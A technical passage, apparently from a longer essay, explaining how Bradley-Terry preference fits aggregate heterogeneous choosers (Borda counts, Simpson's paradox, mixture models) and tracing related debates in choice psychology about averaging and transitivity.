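M's first place is an instance of a general rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when researchers draw pairs uniformly at random, the Bradley-Terry fit orders options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option beats each of the others. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda's 18th-century voting rule, in which a voter ranking four candidates gives them 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, from first choice to last. In the four-option example, M gets 2 points from each group for a total of 6, while A, B and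 C each get 3 + 1 + 0 = 4.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, a tiny change to any one utility cannot improve the likelihood. Setting the derivative to zero for option x gives

Σ p(x over y) = Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y))))

where both sums run over the options y, and p is the pooled frequency. In other words, the model must predict the right total of wins for every option, even where it gets individual pairs wrong. If we count each option as tying with itself, which adds one half to both sides, then the right-hand side becomes the same function for every option:

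f(t) = Σ 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − u(y))))

The function f(t) rises with t, and option x's win total is f(u(x)), so an option with more wins must have a higher utility. Halpern and colleagues trace the matching of win totals back to Zermelo. He and several later authors assumed that the Bradley-Terry model was true, but the result about Borda counts does not need that assumption.

This explains why X stays ahead of Y after the direct comparison. Per 1,000 questions on each pair, X beats the baseline 731 times and beats Y 455 times, for 1,186 wins. Y beats the baseline 634 times and beats X 545 times, for 1,179.

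Borda counts have a reputation for favoring options that many people find acceptable over options that some love and others hate. That may be what we want in a group decision. M beats every rival by two to one, so a committee could reasonably choose it. But it would be a mistake to infer from M's high utility that the members themselves like M best.

The fitted utilities also don't reflect how strongly people prefer one option to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when people always choose the option they prefer, an option's Borda count equals its average percentile in each person's own ranking. They give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. For the low-income minority, the information could determine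 whether they can afford college at all. If 80% of users belong to the high-income group, 80% of the pooled choices favor leaving out the grant, however much the other 20% of users would gain from hearing about it. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no other fitting method can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, because the comparisons don't contain enough information.

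In a small experiment, each option had a position between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equaled its position for everyone. Above 0.8, its utility was twice its position for half the choosers and zero for the other half, so the average utility still equaled the position. The fitted utilities followed the Borda count, not the average utility, and the Borda count ties the option at 0.9 with the option at 0.4.

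### Adding options changes the order

An option's Borda count depends on which other options the researcher includes. Suppose 60 people prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, so the fit puts A first. The researcher then adds B′, a near-copy of B that everyone considers slightly worse. The 60 people rank the options A, B, B′, and the 40 people rank them B, B′, A. A now gets 120 Borda points and B gets 140. The new fit predicts that people will pick B over A 58% of the time, although 60% of them still pick A over B.

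Near-copies are common when a language model writes the options, since many of them give the same answer in different words. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others that gives less weight to options with many close neighbors. But the researcher must first choose how to measure closeness, and different measures lead to different utilities.

Researchers often record only the majority winner of each pair before they fit the model. The utilities then follow a different rule, the Copeland rule, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win. Y would finish ahead of X because it beats both of its rivals, but a 51% majority would count as much as a unanimous one.

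### From the order to the values

Many users of a fitted model care about the size of its utilities as well as their order. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to their size. The researchers trained a language model to predict which of 12 outcomes would follow when a simulated robot arm pushed a cube past an obstacle, such as the cube reaching its target or falling off the table. The outcome depended on friction, delay and a small position error, which the language model was not given. The researchers ran all 80 combinations of these hidden settings, so they knew the true probability of each outcome.

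For each training comparison, a simulated judge saw the actual outcome and chose whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to it. Each of the 80 combinations of hidden settings therefore worked like a chooser with its own fixed preferences, and the training data pooled their comparisons. The researchers then trained the language model with a Bradley-Terry objective that treated the model's outcome probabilities as strengths.

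Before this training, the model put 0.8% of its probability on outcomes that none of the 80 combinations produces. Afterwards it put 39% and 43% there in two runs. An outcome that never happens can win many comparisons if it resembles many outcomes that do, much as M does without being anyone's first choice. Before training, Shi and colleagues had calculated that the closest Bradley-Terry solution places 37.9% of the probability on such outcomes. Using 16 times as many comparisons did not help. Training on the same comparisons with a likelihood that accounted for the judge's rule kept the figure below 1%.

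Their candidates came mostly from the model's own predictions, so some pairs appeared far more often than others. Even the order of the fitted values differed from the Borda order in 107 of 153 cases, as the weights in the projection result would suggest. The Borda theorem covers uniformly drawn pairs, which many real data sets do not have.

### When pooling does little harm

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that pooling preserves the order of average utilities when choosers' deviations from the average are independent across options and follow the same distribution for each, for all but some unusual distributions. Under these conditions, choosers disagree as much about one option as about any other. If the deviations are also normal, every pair has the same variance s², so the formula divides every difference by the same number and the fit is close to a rescaled version of the average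 utilities. The rescaling doesn't change the order, but it makes everyone look less decided than they are.

The order also survives when people share the same utilities but answer with different degrees of care. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes a model of this kind, in which annotator a prefers x to y with log-odds

γ_a (s(x) − s(y))

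The scores s are common to everyone, and γ_a measures the annotator's consistency. Since everyone leans the same way on every pair, a Bradley-Terry fit to uniformly drawn pairs gives the right order, but the gaps between its utilities can still be misleading. Suppose half the annotators have a γ of 3 and the other half answer at random, with a γ of 0. A score difference of 1 gives pooled log-odds of 0.98, and a difference of 2 gives only 1.09, so the two differences look almost the same in the pooled answers.

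A researcher who knows who gave each answer can estimate γ for every annotator and give the careless ones less weight. This helps if carelessness is the only problem. But if γ cannot be negative, the model cannot describe well a person who consistently holds the opposite view. That person's estimated γ will be close to zero, as if they answered almost at random, and their answers will get very little weight.

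If everyone has a fixed ranking and puts x above y, then x has the higher Borda count, so a fit to uniformly drawn pairs gives x the higher utility. Uneven sampling can break this guarantee, and so can the design of a reward model. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and others about models that score an option as a weighted sum of its features, instead of giving each option a free utility. Such a model can reverse a unanimous preference, even when it is fitted to every person's answer to every question, because the weights that suit the other comparisons may be wrong for this one.

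### Fitting a spread for each option

Unequal disagreement moves Y below X, so one possible remedy is to estimate the disagreement about each option. Siththaranjan and colleagues do this with a reward model that outputs a mean and a variance for every text. For pairs of options, this is the Thurstonian model.

The researchers used a data set in which they knew the source of the mixture. Raters had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot answers in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained an ordinary reward model on each half and a third on the whole set, then tested all three on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on harmlessness and 25% for the model trained on both.

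The models with variances detected the mixture without access to the labels. Differences between the texts accounted for 89% of the variation in utility in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% in the combined data. Scoring each answer by the low end of its estimated range reduced the combined model's preference for harmful answers to 20%, or to 13% in a version that did not assume a normal distribution.

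A large fitted variance can still come from two sources, as the sum of W and B showed. Siththaranjan and colleagues count noisy judgment among the hidden influences their method picks up. They could interpret the drop from 0.89 to 0.53 as a conflict between two standards because they had combined the two halves themselves.

No set of variances can produce the cycle in the four-option example either, because the Thurstonian formula always gives the option with the higher mean more than half of the choices. A separate distribution for each option also does not record which tastes go together. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, point out that this matters for sequences of events. Suppose half the population loves A and half loves B. The two distributions are the same whether or not the same people love both. If different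 people love each, a plan that delivers both A and B gives everyone one thing they love. If the same people love both, the plan gives them everything they love and gives the other half of the population nothing they love.

### Recovering the groups

A mixture model addresses the problem more directly: it assumes that the population contains several types of chooser, each with its own Bradley-Terry utilities, and estimates the types and their utilities together. In the four-option example, it would estimate three rankings instead of one.

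*Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2015) gives a method with a mathematical guarantee. For each user, the method computes each option's net wins, the number of times it won minus the number of times it lost. In group 1, someone who answers all six questions has net wins of 3 for A, 1 for M, −1 for B and −3 for C. The method then groups users with similar net wins and fits a separate Bradley-Terry model to each group. Net wins are useful because individual answers are sparse and noisy. With 100 options there are 4,950 possible pairs, so two users with identical tastes may have answered no question in common, but their 100 net-win totals can still be compared.

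Wu and colleagues proved that, with m options and n users of r types, about r × max(m, n) × log m × (log n)² comparisons per type are enough to estimate almost all users' utilities accurately. If there are about as many users as options, the number of comparisons needed from each user grows roughly with r² and only slowly with the number of options. The proof assumes that the types are equally large and that their utilities are independent random draws, so it does not guarantee that the method can find a small minority or separate two types that disagree about a single option.

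As with the 105 people, all of this requires a record of which answers came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that one comparison per person is too few, but that under some conditions on the structure of preferences, two are enough to identify all the types and their sizes. A second answer from each person helps distinguish the mixture of enthusiasts and indifferent people from a population where everyone has log-odds of 1.05, because 61% of people in the mixture would pick A twice in a row, compared with 55% in the uniform population.

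The researcher also has to decide how many types there are. Researchers commonly fit models with one, two, three or more types and compare how well they fit. Pearce and Erosheva (2023), in *Modeling Preferences*, instead estimate the number along with the model's other parameters. Their model combines rankings with numerical ratings, and they apply it to peer reviews and to a survey of Japanese adults' tastes in sushi.

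Dividing people into types may be only a convenient simplification, even when the number of types is correct. Wu and colleagues assume that everyone of the same type has identical utilities. If tastes vary within a type, the model fitted to that type is still only the closest fit to a pool of different preferences. It therefore understates strong preferences and undervalues divisive options, though less than a single model fitted to everyone would.

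## Simpson's paradox in comparison data

Uneven sampling can make fitted utilities reverse a preference order that every chooser shares. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group disappears or reverses in the combined data.

*The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis, 2021) illustrates the paradox with a well-known medical study that compared open surgery for kidney stones with a less invasive procedure that removes the stone through a small puncture.

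| | Success with open surgery | Success with the puncture procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All stones | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Surgery had the higher success rate for small stones and for large ones, but the lower rate overall. Large stones are harder to treat, and they made up 75% of the surgery cases but only 23% of the puncture cases.

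A treatment's overall success rate is a weighted average of its rates in the groups:

overall rate = Σ w_g r_g

Here r_g is the treatment's success rate in group g, and w_g is the share of its cases in that group. A reversal requires the two treatments to have different weights, because with the same weights, the treatment that does better in every group must also do better overall. Jadidinejad and his coauthors recalculated the rates as if both treatments had been used on the same mix of stones, about half of them small. Surgery then had the higher success rate, 83% to 78%.

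### Why direct comparisons are safe

This kind of reversal cannot happen when choosers compare A and B directly. Each answer counts for one option and against the other, so the group weights are the same for both. If one group picks A over B 60% of the time and another does so 90% of the time, the pooled frequency lies between 60% and 90%, however many answers each group gives. So if a majority of answers in every group are for A, a majority of the pooled answers are too.

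Fitted utilities do not have this protection, because the model also uses comparisons of A and B with other options.

### A reversal through a third option

Suppose two groups of choosers follow Bradley-Terry models. Everyone in both groups prefers A to B with log-odds of 1, so they pick A over B 73% of the time. Group 1 likes a third option, C, least, while group 2 likes it best. In group 1, the log-odds of being picked over C are 2 for A and 1 for B. In group 2, they are −1 and −2. A researcher never asks anyone to choose between A and B, but collects 100 answers on each of the other two pairs.

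| | A against C | B against C |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 answers, 88% for A | 90 answers, 73% for B |
| Group 2 | 90 answers, 27% for A | 10 answers, 12% for B |
| Pooled | 33% for A | 67% for B |

A does better against C than B does in both groups. But most of A's comparisons with C come from the group that likes C, and most of B's come from the group that doesn't. The fit therefore puts A's utility 0.71 below C's and B's utility 0.71 above it. From this difference of 1.42, the model predicts that people will pick A over B only 20% of the time.

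The quality of the fit does not reveal Simpson's paradox. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that when an option has a single opponent, and has both won and lost against it, the fitted model reproduces the observed frequency exactly, so its error on the pooled frequencies is zero.

Adding some direct comparisons of A and B may not correct the order. With 50 of them, 73% in A's favor, the fitted model still ranks B first and predicts that people will pick A 45% of the time. A moves ahead only when there are 74 direct comparisons.

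Uneven sampling can also create a preference where none exists. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (2025) describes this variant, Yule's association paradox, in which no group shows a relationship but the combined data do. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, and the log-odds of choosing either one over C are 1.5 in group 1 and −1.5 in group 2. With the same uneven sampling as before, the fitted model predicts that people will pick B over A 90% of the time.

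Noothigattu and colleagues construct a reversal in which both groups compare options A and C directly. In one group's data set, A beats C in 6 of 10 comparisons and C beats B in 100 of 101. In the other, A again beats C in 6 of 10, and B beats A in 100 of 101. A Thurstonian model with equal variances ranks A above C in each data set. When they fit the same model to both data sets together, its utilities give C a 98% chance of beating A, although A won 12 of their 20 direct comparisons.

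The pooled data contain a chain, C over B and B over A, but each link comes from a different data set. Noothigattu and colleagues consider the model's behavior sensible. It is sensible if the data come from a single noisy chooser, since about 200 lopsided answers should outweigh 20 nearly even ones. But the data could also come from two choosers, one who ranks B last and another who ranks B first. In that case, both prefer A to C, and neither agrees with both links.

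### Designs that prevent a reversal

The same paper proves that the fit must rank A above B, respecting a shared preference for A, if A beats B more often than B beats A and, against every other option, A has more wins and fewer losses than B. If a fit ranked B above A under this condition, swapping their utilities would raise the likelihood, so it could not have been the best fit. The proof covers the Bradley-Terry model and the Thurstonian model with equal variances. In the example with C, the condition fails because A has 33 wins against C and B has 67.

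If every chooser prefers A to B and spreads their answers evenly over the pairs, the pooled data will meet the condition, apart from chance, even if some choosers answer more questions than others. A person who answers ten times as many questions as each of the others has ten times the weight on every pair, so the extra weight cannot cause a reversal.

The mix of choosers has to be the same for every pair, even when each pair has the same number of answers. Suppose the log-odds of beating C are 4 for A and 3 for B in group 1, and −3 and −4 in group 2. A researcher collects 100 answers on each of the three pairs. For A against C, 10 answers come from group 1 and 90 from group 2, and for B against C the split is reversed. A wins about 87 comparisons in total and B about 113, so the fit ranks B first even though everyone prefers A to B.

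Many ways of collecting data break this rule. If a researcher has thousands of pairs and each person answers only a few, different people will answer different pairs. The mix of people can differ systematically from pair to pair if the researcher sends medical questions to doctors and legal questions to lawyers, or if some pairs appear mostly in one language. The same problem arises when a researcher pools answers from several language models but takes more samples from one model on some pairs than on others.

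Deleting refusals can unbalance a design that began balanced. Suppose the researcher asks each group 90 questions about A against C and 90 about B against C. Group 1 refuses 80 of the questions about A, and group 2 refuses 80 of those about B. The remaining answers have the same proportions as the table above, so they produce the same reversal.

Chatbot Arena has a very uneven design. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) describes a release of 135,634 votes on 53 models, with prompts in 126 detected languages. Each prompt yields a vote on only one pair of models, so nobody knows how the same person would have judged the other pairs on that prompt.

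The set of models on Chatbot Arena also changes over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that, besides 47 models publicly listed as retired, the site had cut the sampling of 205 others to almost nothing. The researchers simulated the possible effect with four models, A to D, and two kinds of task. B beats D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. When the tasks shifted from the first kind toward the second and D left halfway through, the remaining three models ended up in a different order than when D stayed.

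### Has anyone observed a reversal?

The simulation is not a strict case of Simpson's paradox, because the two kinds of task favor different models. The same is true of the closest cases in real data.

Jadidinejad and his coauthors compared recommendation systems on the MovieLens data set of film ratings. On a standard measure of ranking quality, one system scored 0.373 and another 0.369. The researchers then separated out the four most-rated films, which supplied about 1% of the test ratings. On the other 99%, the second system scored higher, 0.350 to 0.339. The first system's overall lead came from the four popular films, where it scored 0.695 to the second's 0.418.

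They found a similar pattern in music ratings from Yahoo!. Some users had also rated songs that Yahoo! picked at random, so popularity could not affect which songs they rated. On these ratings, the system that had looked worse in the ordinary test scored slightly higher, 0.172 to 0.169. Weighting the scores for popular and other songs by their share of the ratings had already given the same order. This is good evidence that uneven exposure can change a comparison in practice, but the systems' order differed between the two groups of songs, so the overall result did not reverse an order that held in both.

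Votes on language models also differ between groups. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divided Chatbot Arena votes by the language of the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model on the pooled votes but was markedly weak in some languages. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested language models for social bias and found a harmful side effect of training that was not visible in the overall results but appeared once the researchers separated ambiguous questions from clear ones. Neither finding involves a preference that every group shares.

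A strict reversal would be detectable in data with enough direct comparisons. In the example with C, the log-odds for A over B are 1 in direct answers but −1.42 when inferred through C. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes to compare direct log-odds with those inferred through shared opponents, for each pair of models with at least three such opponents. For models from different developers, the direct log-odds rose by 0.99 for each unit increase in the inferred log-odds, close to the ideal of 1.

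The check found errors for closely related models, but mostly in the size of the preference. For example, the fitted scores give yi-large-preview a 55% chance of beating yi-large, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive votes. Bakshi and colleagues also reweighted the votes so that related and unrelated pairs had the same mix of prompts, and this barely changed the results. Large reversals are therefore unlikely to be common in these votes. An average over many pairs could still hide a few, and the method cannot check a pair without direct votes.

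A strict reversal can be shown mathematically for utilities fitted to the choices of people or language models, but there appears to be no documented case. It remains a serious possibility wherever sampling is uneven and direct comparisons are scarce.

### Repairs

The best protection is to balance the design before collecting any answers. In the example with C, 50 answers from each group on each pair would give pooled frequencies of 57% for A and 43% for B. The fit would predict that people pick A over B 65% of the time. The order is right, but pooling shrinks the preference from its true value of 73%.

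Balance is easier with language models because a researcher can ask the same model every question under every condition. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, did this with seven models and 50 options per task. They asked about all 1,225 pairs in four wordings and both option orders, and planned the same number of samples for each combination. If a model prefers A to B under every wording and order, uneven sampling of those conditions cannot reverse that preference in the fit.

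When the answers have already been collected, the researcher can fit a separate model to each group. In the example, both fits give A a utility 1 above B's. Separate fits require enough data in every group. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) fits separate Bradley-Terry rankings to Chatbot Arena votes by language and task, but gives no separate ranking to languages with fewer than 50 votes. The ranking for a whole language family often works for these languages, though it is again fitted to a mixture of languages.

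Reweighting keeps all the answers in one model. The researcher could count each of group 1's 10 answers about A five times and scale down group 2's 90, so that each group has half the weight. But then a few unusual answers among the 10 can change the result. Jadidinejad and his coauthors found that weighting each rating individually by its estimated chance of appearing gave no significant improvement over the ordinary test, but that dividing the ratings into a few groups worked better.

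A researcher can also add the group to the utility model. Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, studies a version inspired by home advantage in sports:

log-odds of x over y = u(x) − u(y) + γz

The number z represents the circumstances of a comparison, and γ measures how much they matter. In the example, z could be 1 when group 1 compares an option with C and −1 when group 2 does. The fitted utility of A is then 0.5 above that of C, the utility of B is 0.5 below it, and γ is 1.5. The fit reproduces the frequencies in all four cells of the table and correctly predicts that A is chosen over B 73% of the time. In Yan's simulations, leaving out z caused errors in the utilities that did not shrink as the number of options grew.

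This method needs some overlap between the groups. If only group 1 compared A with C and only group 2 compared B with C, we could not tell whether A did better than B because people prefer it or because group 1 dislikes C. Yan states the general requirement as a rank condition, under which no combination of the utilities can reproduce the effect of z.

All of these corrections require the researcher to know which group gave each answer, because a uniform population that prefers B to A could also produce the pooled frequencies of 33% and 67%.

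Mixture models infer unrecorded groups from the answers. Chawla and colleagues tested theirs on artificial data and found that it recovered up to four groups well but did worse with five. Their model assumes that each group's share of the answers is the same for every pair, which is reasonable for their balanced design but false in the example with C. If both groups prefer A to B and their shares stay constant, A must do better against C than B does. The model could therefore fit the 33% and 67% only by adding a nonexistent group that prefers B.

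Random assignment can protect against bias from groups that nobody recorded. If the researcher assigns choosers to pairs at random, every pair gets roughly the same mix of choosers, and the remaining differences shrink as the number of choosers grows. The researcher still has to count refusals separately for each pair, since refusals can undo the balance after the assignment.

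## Experiments on people and the tests they produced

Psychologists mostly want to explain how individuals choose, but they often report averages. In moral psychology, for instance, researchers may claim that people judge one act to be worse than another without reporting how many participants did so. McManus, Young and Sweetman (2023) call this the group-to-person generalizability problem. In their survey of researchers and laypeople, most respondents took claims based on group averages to describe most participants. Most also thought that any claim supporting a theory about individuals should describe most participants.

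### Averages that describe nobody

An average can have a different shape from every curve that went into it. In *Combining Information from Multiple Participants*, Farrell and Lewandowsky simulate 100 learners over 120 trials. Each learner guesses, with 50% success, until a sudden insight, and then improves by nearly the same amount on every trial. The insight comes almost at once for some learners and only after about 80 trials for others. The average rises smoothly from the first trial, although no individual learner improves that way. The simulation closely matches the results of a 1953 experiment on rats. Averages have also misled researchers about people. Psychologists long thought that skill improves with practice according to a power law, until a study of individual learners in 2000 found that exponential curves fit better.

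Averaging can also make a wrong model fit. The similarity-choice model describes experiments in which people see one item at a time and have to name it. The probability of answering j when the item is i is

P(j | i) = s(i, j) b(j) / Σ_k s(i, k) b(k)

Here s(i, j) is the similarity of the two items, which must be the same in both directions, and b(j) is the person's general tendency to answer j. Ashby, Maddox and Lee (1994), in *On the Dangers of Averaging Across Subjects When Using Multidimensional Scaling*, found that this model often fits averaged data extremely well even when it fits none of the individual subjects. They found the same for multidimensional scaling, which places items on a map so that similar ones lie close together. They suggest this happens because averaging makes the data more symmetric, and both models assume symmetry.

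For example, suppose someone names the letters O, Q and C correctly 70% of the time. This person mistakes O for Q, Q for C and C for O 20% of the time each, and makes the opposite mistakes 10% of the time each. In the similarity-choice model, the first three error rates must have the same product as the three opposite rates. Here the products are 0.008 and 0.001, so the model cannot fit. A second person has the two sets of error rates swapped, so the model cannot fit that person either. But when the two people's rates are averaged, every error rate is 15%, and the model fits perfectly.

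In research on choice, much of the debate about averages concerns context effects, in which adding a third option changes how people choose between the first two. In the attraction effect, an option gains share when researchers add a similar but worse one. In the similarity effect, an option loses share when they add a similar one that is just as good. In the compromise effect, an option gains share when the added one makes it the middle option. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that all three reliably change the options' relative shares. Other researchers, including Huang, Johnson and Regenwetter, consider this work's reliance on aggregate choice proportions a limitation.

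Liew, Howe and Little tested these effects in 2016 with a criminal case, as the Psychonomic Society's *Betrayed by averaging* describes. Participants saw how strong two eyewitnesses' testimony was against each of three suspects, then chose the one they thought was guilty. On average they picked the three about equally often, so there appeared to be no compromise effect. But when the researchers grouped participants with similar choices, they found six clusters, none of which looked like the average. One showed a strong compromise effect, another favored one of the extreme suspects, and the other four favored the opposite extreme.

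An average can also combine effects that few individuals show together. When people recall a list of words, average recall is often better for the first and last words. Farrell and Lewandowsky cite a study in which some people mostly remembered the first words, some mostly the last, and only some showed both effects. If the three context effects are spread among people in a similar way, a theory that produces all three in one person may describe nobody. Liew and his coauthors consider this a serious risk because researchers judge theories of choice by whether they reproduce the patterns found in experiments.

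The theory that fits a population may even compete with the one its members follow, as Chen, Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2021) point out in *Collective Choice May Tell Nothing About Anyone’s Individual Preferences*. Suppose half of a shop's customers choose phones only by price and half only by screen size. The shop sells a cheap phone with a small screen, an expensive one with a large screen, and one in between. Customers split 50–50 on every pair, as they would if they all weighed price against size and found the three phones equally good. A small discount on the cheap phone would win over everyone who weighed the two, but it would not change the choice of any customer in this shop. Chen and colleagues stress that replication, large samples and high-quality data cannot reveal the mistake, because the even split is correct for the population.

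### Asking the same person twice

More answers from each person can reveal it. Suppose a person picks A over B with probability p each time. Two of that person's answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If m is the average of p over everyone, two different people agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². Averaging the first expression over everyone and subtracting the second gives

self-agreement − agreement between people = 2 Var(p)

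where Var(p) is the variance of p across people. The gap is zero if everyone is the same noisy chooser. For the 105 people with fixed rankings, self-agreement is 100%, while two different people agree about A and B only 56% of the time.

*Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) reanalyzed an experiment in which 327 people chose twice between each pair of five gambles. For one pair, 181 people picked the safer gamble both times, 75 picked the riskier one both times, and 71 switched, so self-agreement was 78%. The safer gamble received 66% of the answers, so two people selected at random would have agreed only 55% of the time. By the formula, stable differences between people account for about half of the variation in the pooled answers.

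Birnbaum also tested whether people's second answers were independent of their first, as they would be if everyone had the same preferences and answers varied only through random error. He rejected independence for all ten pairs. The smallest chi-square statistic was 77, and a value of 6.6 would have been significant at the 1% level.

Self-agreement can reflect more than preference, because people may remember their earlier answer or press the same button whatever the question. Researchers therefore put other questions between the repeats and swap the positions of the options, so that someone who always presses the left button contradicts themselves every time.

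### Choice frequencies or whole answer patterns?

Psychologists also had a long dispute about how to analyze people's answers to repeated questions. It began with transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, which every utility model assumes. In 1969 Amos Tversky had eight people choose between pairs of gambles drawn from a set of five, 20 times for each pair. He had selected the eight from 18 volunteers because a preliminary test suggested that they were prone to violating transitivity. He counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it most of the time, and concluded that some people's preferences were intransitive.

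Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that this confuses changing preferences with contradictory ones. They imagine a student who offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places three times a week. She picks the alumni center over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni center two thirds of the time. She always picks the place closer to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building each day, so she seems irrational even though she has one consistent ranking on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays.

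A second adviser picks the alumni center over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70% of the time. The majority choices form a consistent ranking, with the alumni center first, the library second and the coffee shop third. But the frequencies for alumni center over library, library over coffee shop and coffee shop over alumni center are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, which add up to 2.1. The triangle inequalities allow at most 2, so no mixture of rankings can produce these frequencies.

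Regenwetter and colleagues therefore replaced Tversky's majority rule with the triangle inequalities. Six of the eight people in Tversky's data violated the inequalities, but chance could easily explain all but one of these violations. The researchers then ran their own experiment on 18 students, without preselecting them. The students chose between five gambles in each of three sets: an updated version of Tversky's, one with equal expected values, and one with prizes such as movie rentals. They saw every pair 20 times, with other questions in between. Only two of the 54 resulting data sets violated the inequalities significantly, and both came from the same student.

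Birnbaum replied that a test based only on choice frequencies cannot identify what kind of preferences produced them. In his examples, a person answers all three questions about A, B and C in each of 100 rounds. The table shows two of these examples.

| Answers in one round | Rounds, first person | Rounds, second person |
|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, A over C | 33 | 0 |
| A over B, C over B, C over A | 33 | 0 |
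| B over A, B over C, C over A | 34 | 0 |
| A over B, B over C, C over A | 0 | 66 |
| B over A, C over B, A over C | 0 | 34 |
| **Total for A over B** | 66 | 66 |
| **Total for B over C** | 67 | 66 |
| **Total for C over A** | 67 | 66 |

The first person gives a consistent ranking in every round, and the second person never does. Their choice frequencies are almost identical, and both satisfy the triangle inequalities. Regenwetter and colleagues estimated that their test would reject about 77% of alternatives drawn at random from outside the limits set by these inequalities, but the second person's frequencies fall within those limits. More rounds would not reveal the second person's inconsistency, so a researcher has to look at which answers occurred together in the same round.

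The limits can also reject someone who does have a ranking. Suppose a person always prefers X to Y and Y to Z but presses the wrong button 10% of the time for the pairs X–Y and Y–Z and 30% of the time for X–Z. The frequencies for X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X are then 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the same as the second adviser's.

Researchers also disagree about independence. Regenwetter and colleagues' statistical test treats a person's answers as independent draws, as if the person took a new slip from Block and Marschak's hat before every question. Birnbaum reanalyzed their data, comparing each student's 20 repetitions with one another. For 15 of the 18 students, repetitions that were further apart tended to be less similar, which would not happen if the answers were independent. In *Reply* (2013), Cha, Choi and colleagues answered that his tests had unknown false-positive rates and that the results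 did not replicate within participants. Birnbaum disputed this in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (2013).

Birnbaum is right that choice frequencies cannot identify a mixture, and Regenwetter and colleagues had acknowledged that many mixtures fit the same frequencies. They had considered analyzing whole answer patterns, but thought this would take more extensive experiments than anyone had yet done. The two sides also agreed on much of the substance. Birnbaum accepted that the existing evidence for cycles was weak. Among the 183 most consistent of his 327 participants, 77% shared a single ranking and another 9% held its exact reverse.

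### Separating preferences from errors

Birnbaum's own method is the true-and-error model. It assumes that a person's true preferences stay fixed during a short session, but that the person sometimes gives the wrong answer, for example by misreading the question. Let p be the probability that the person truly prefers A to B, and e the probability of an error on this question. If the researcher asks it twice in a session, then

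P(A both times) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

P(B both times) = (1 − p)(1 − e)² + pe²

P(one of each) = 2e(1 − e)

Someone who picks A twice either prefers A and made no errors, or prefers B and made two. The last line does not contain p, so the researcher can calculate the error rate from the switches alone. Of the 327 people, 22% switched on the pair of gambles described earlier, which gives an error rate of 12%. At that rate, about 72% of people must truly prefer the safer gamble for it to receive 66% of the answers.

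In a group study, p is the share of people who prefer A, while in a study of one person over many sessions, it is the share of sessions in which that person prefers A. The equations are identical, so, as with random utility models, the researcher needs to know whether the answers came from a group or from one person.

When people answer a single question twice, a good fit is weak evidence for the true-and-error model, because the model fits whenever switches from A to B are about as common as switches from B to A. They would also be about equally common among the coffee and tea drinkers who leaned one way or the other with varying strength, 32% of whom would give two different answers. Under the model, these drinkers would appear to have firm preferences, 67% of them for coffee, and to each answer wrongly 20% of the time.

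Asking about three pairs makes the test much stricter. There are then eight possible true patterns (six rankings and two cycles), and each pair has its own error rate. If the researcher asks about every pair twice in a session, the model must predict the frequencies of 64 combinations of answers with only ten free parameters. Asking twice also helps distinguish errors from true cycles. With error rates of 10%, someone who truly ranks the options A, B, C has an 8.1% chance of answering A over B, B over C and C over A the first time, but only a 0.7% chance of doing so both times. Someone whose true preferences form that cycle has a 53% chance of giving those answers both times.

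Regenwetter and colleagues consider error models reasonable for highly consistent people. But many people split their choices almost evenly, and the researchers find it unsatisfying to call nearly half of someone's answers mistakes. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors*, notes that not everyone thinks the true-and-error model is uniquely suited to testing transitivity, but accepts it as a logically coherent alternative.

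### Sixty answers to each question

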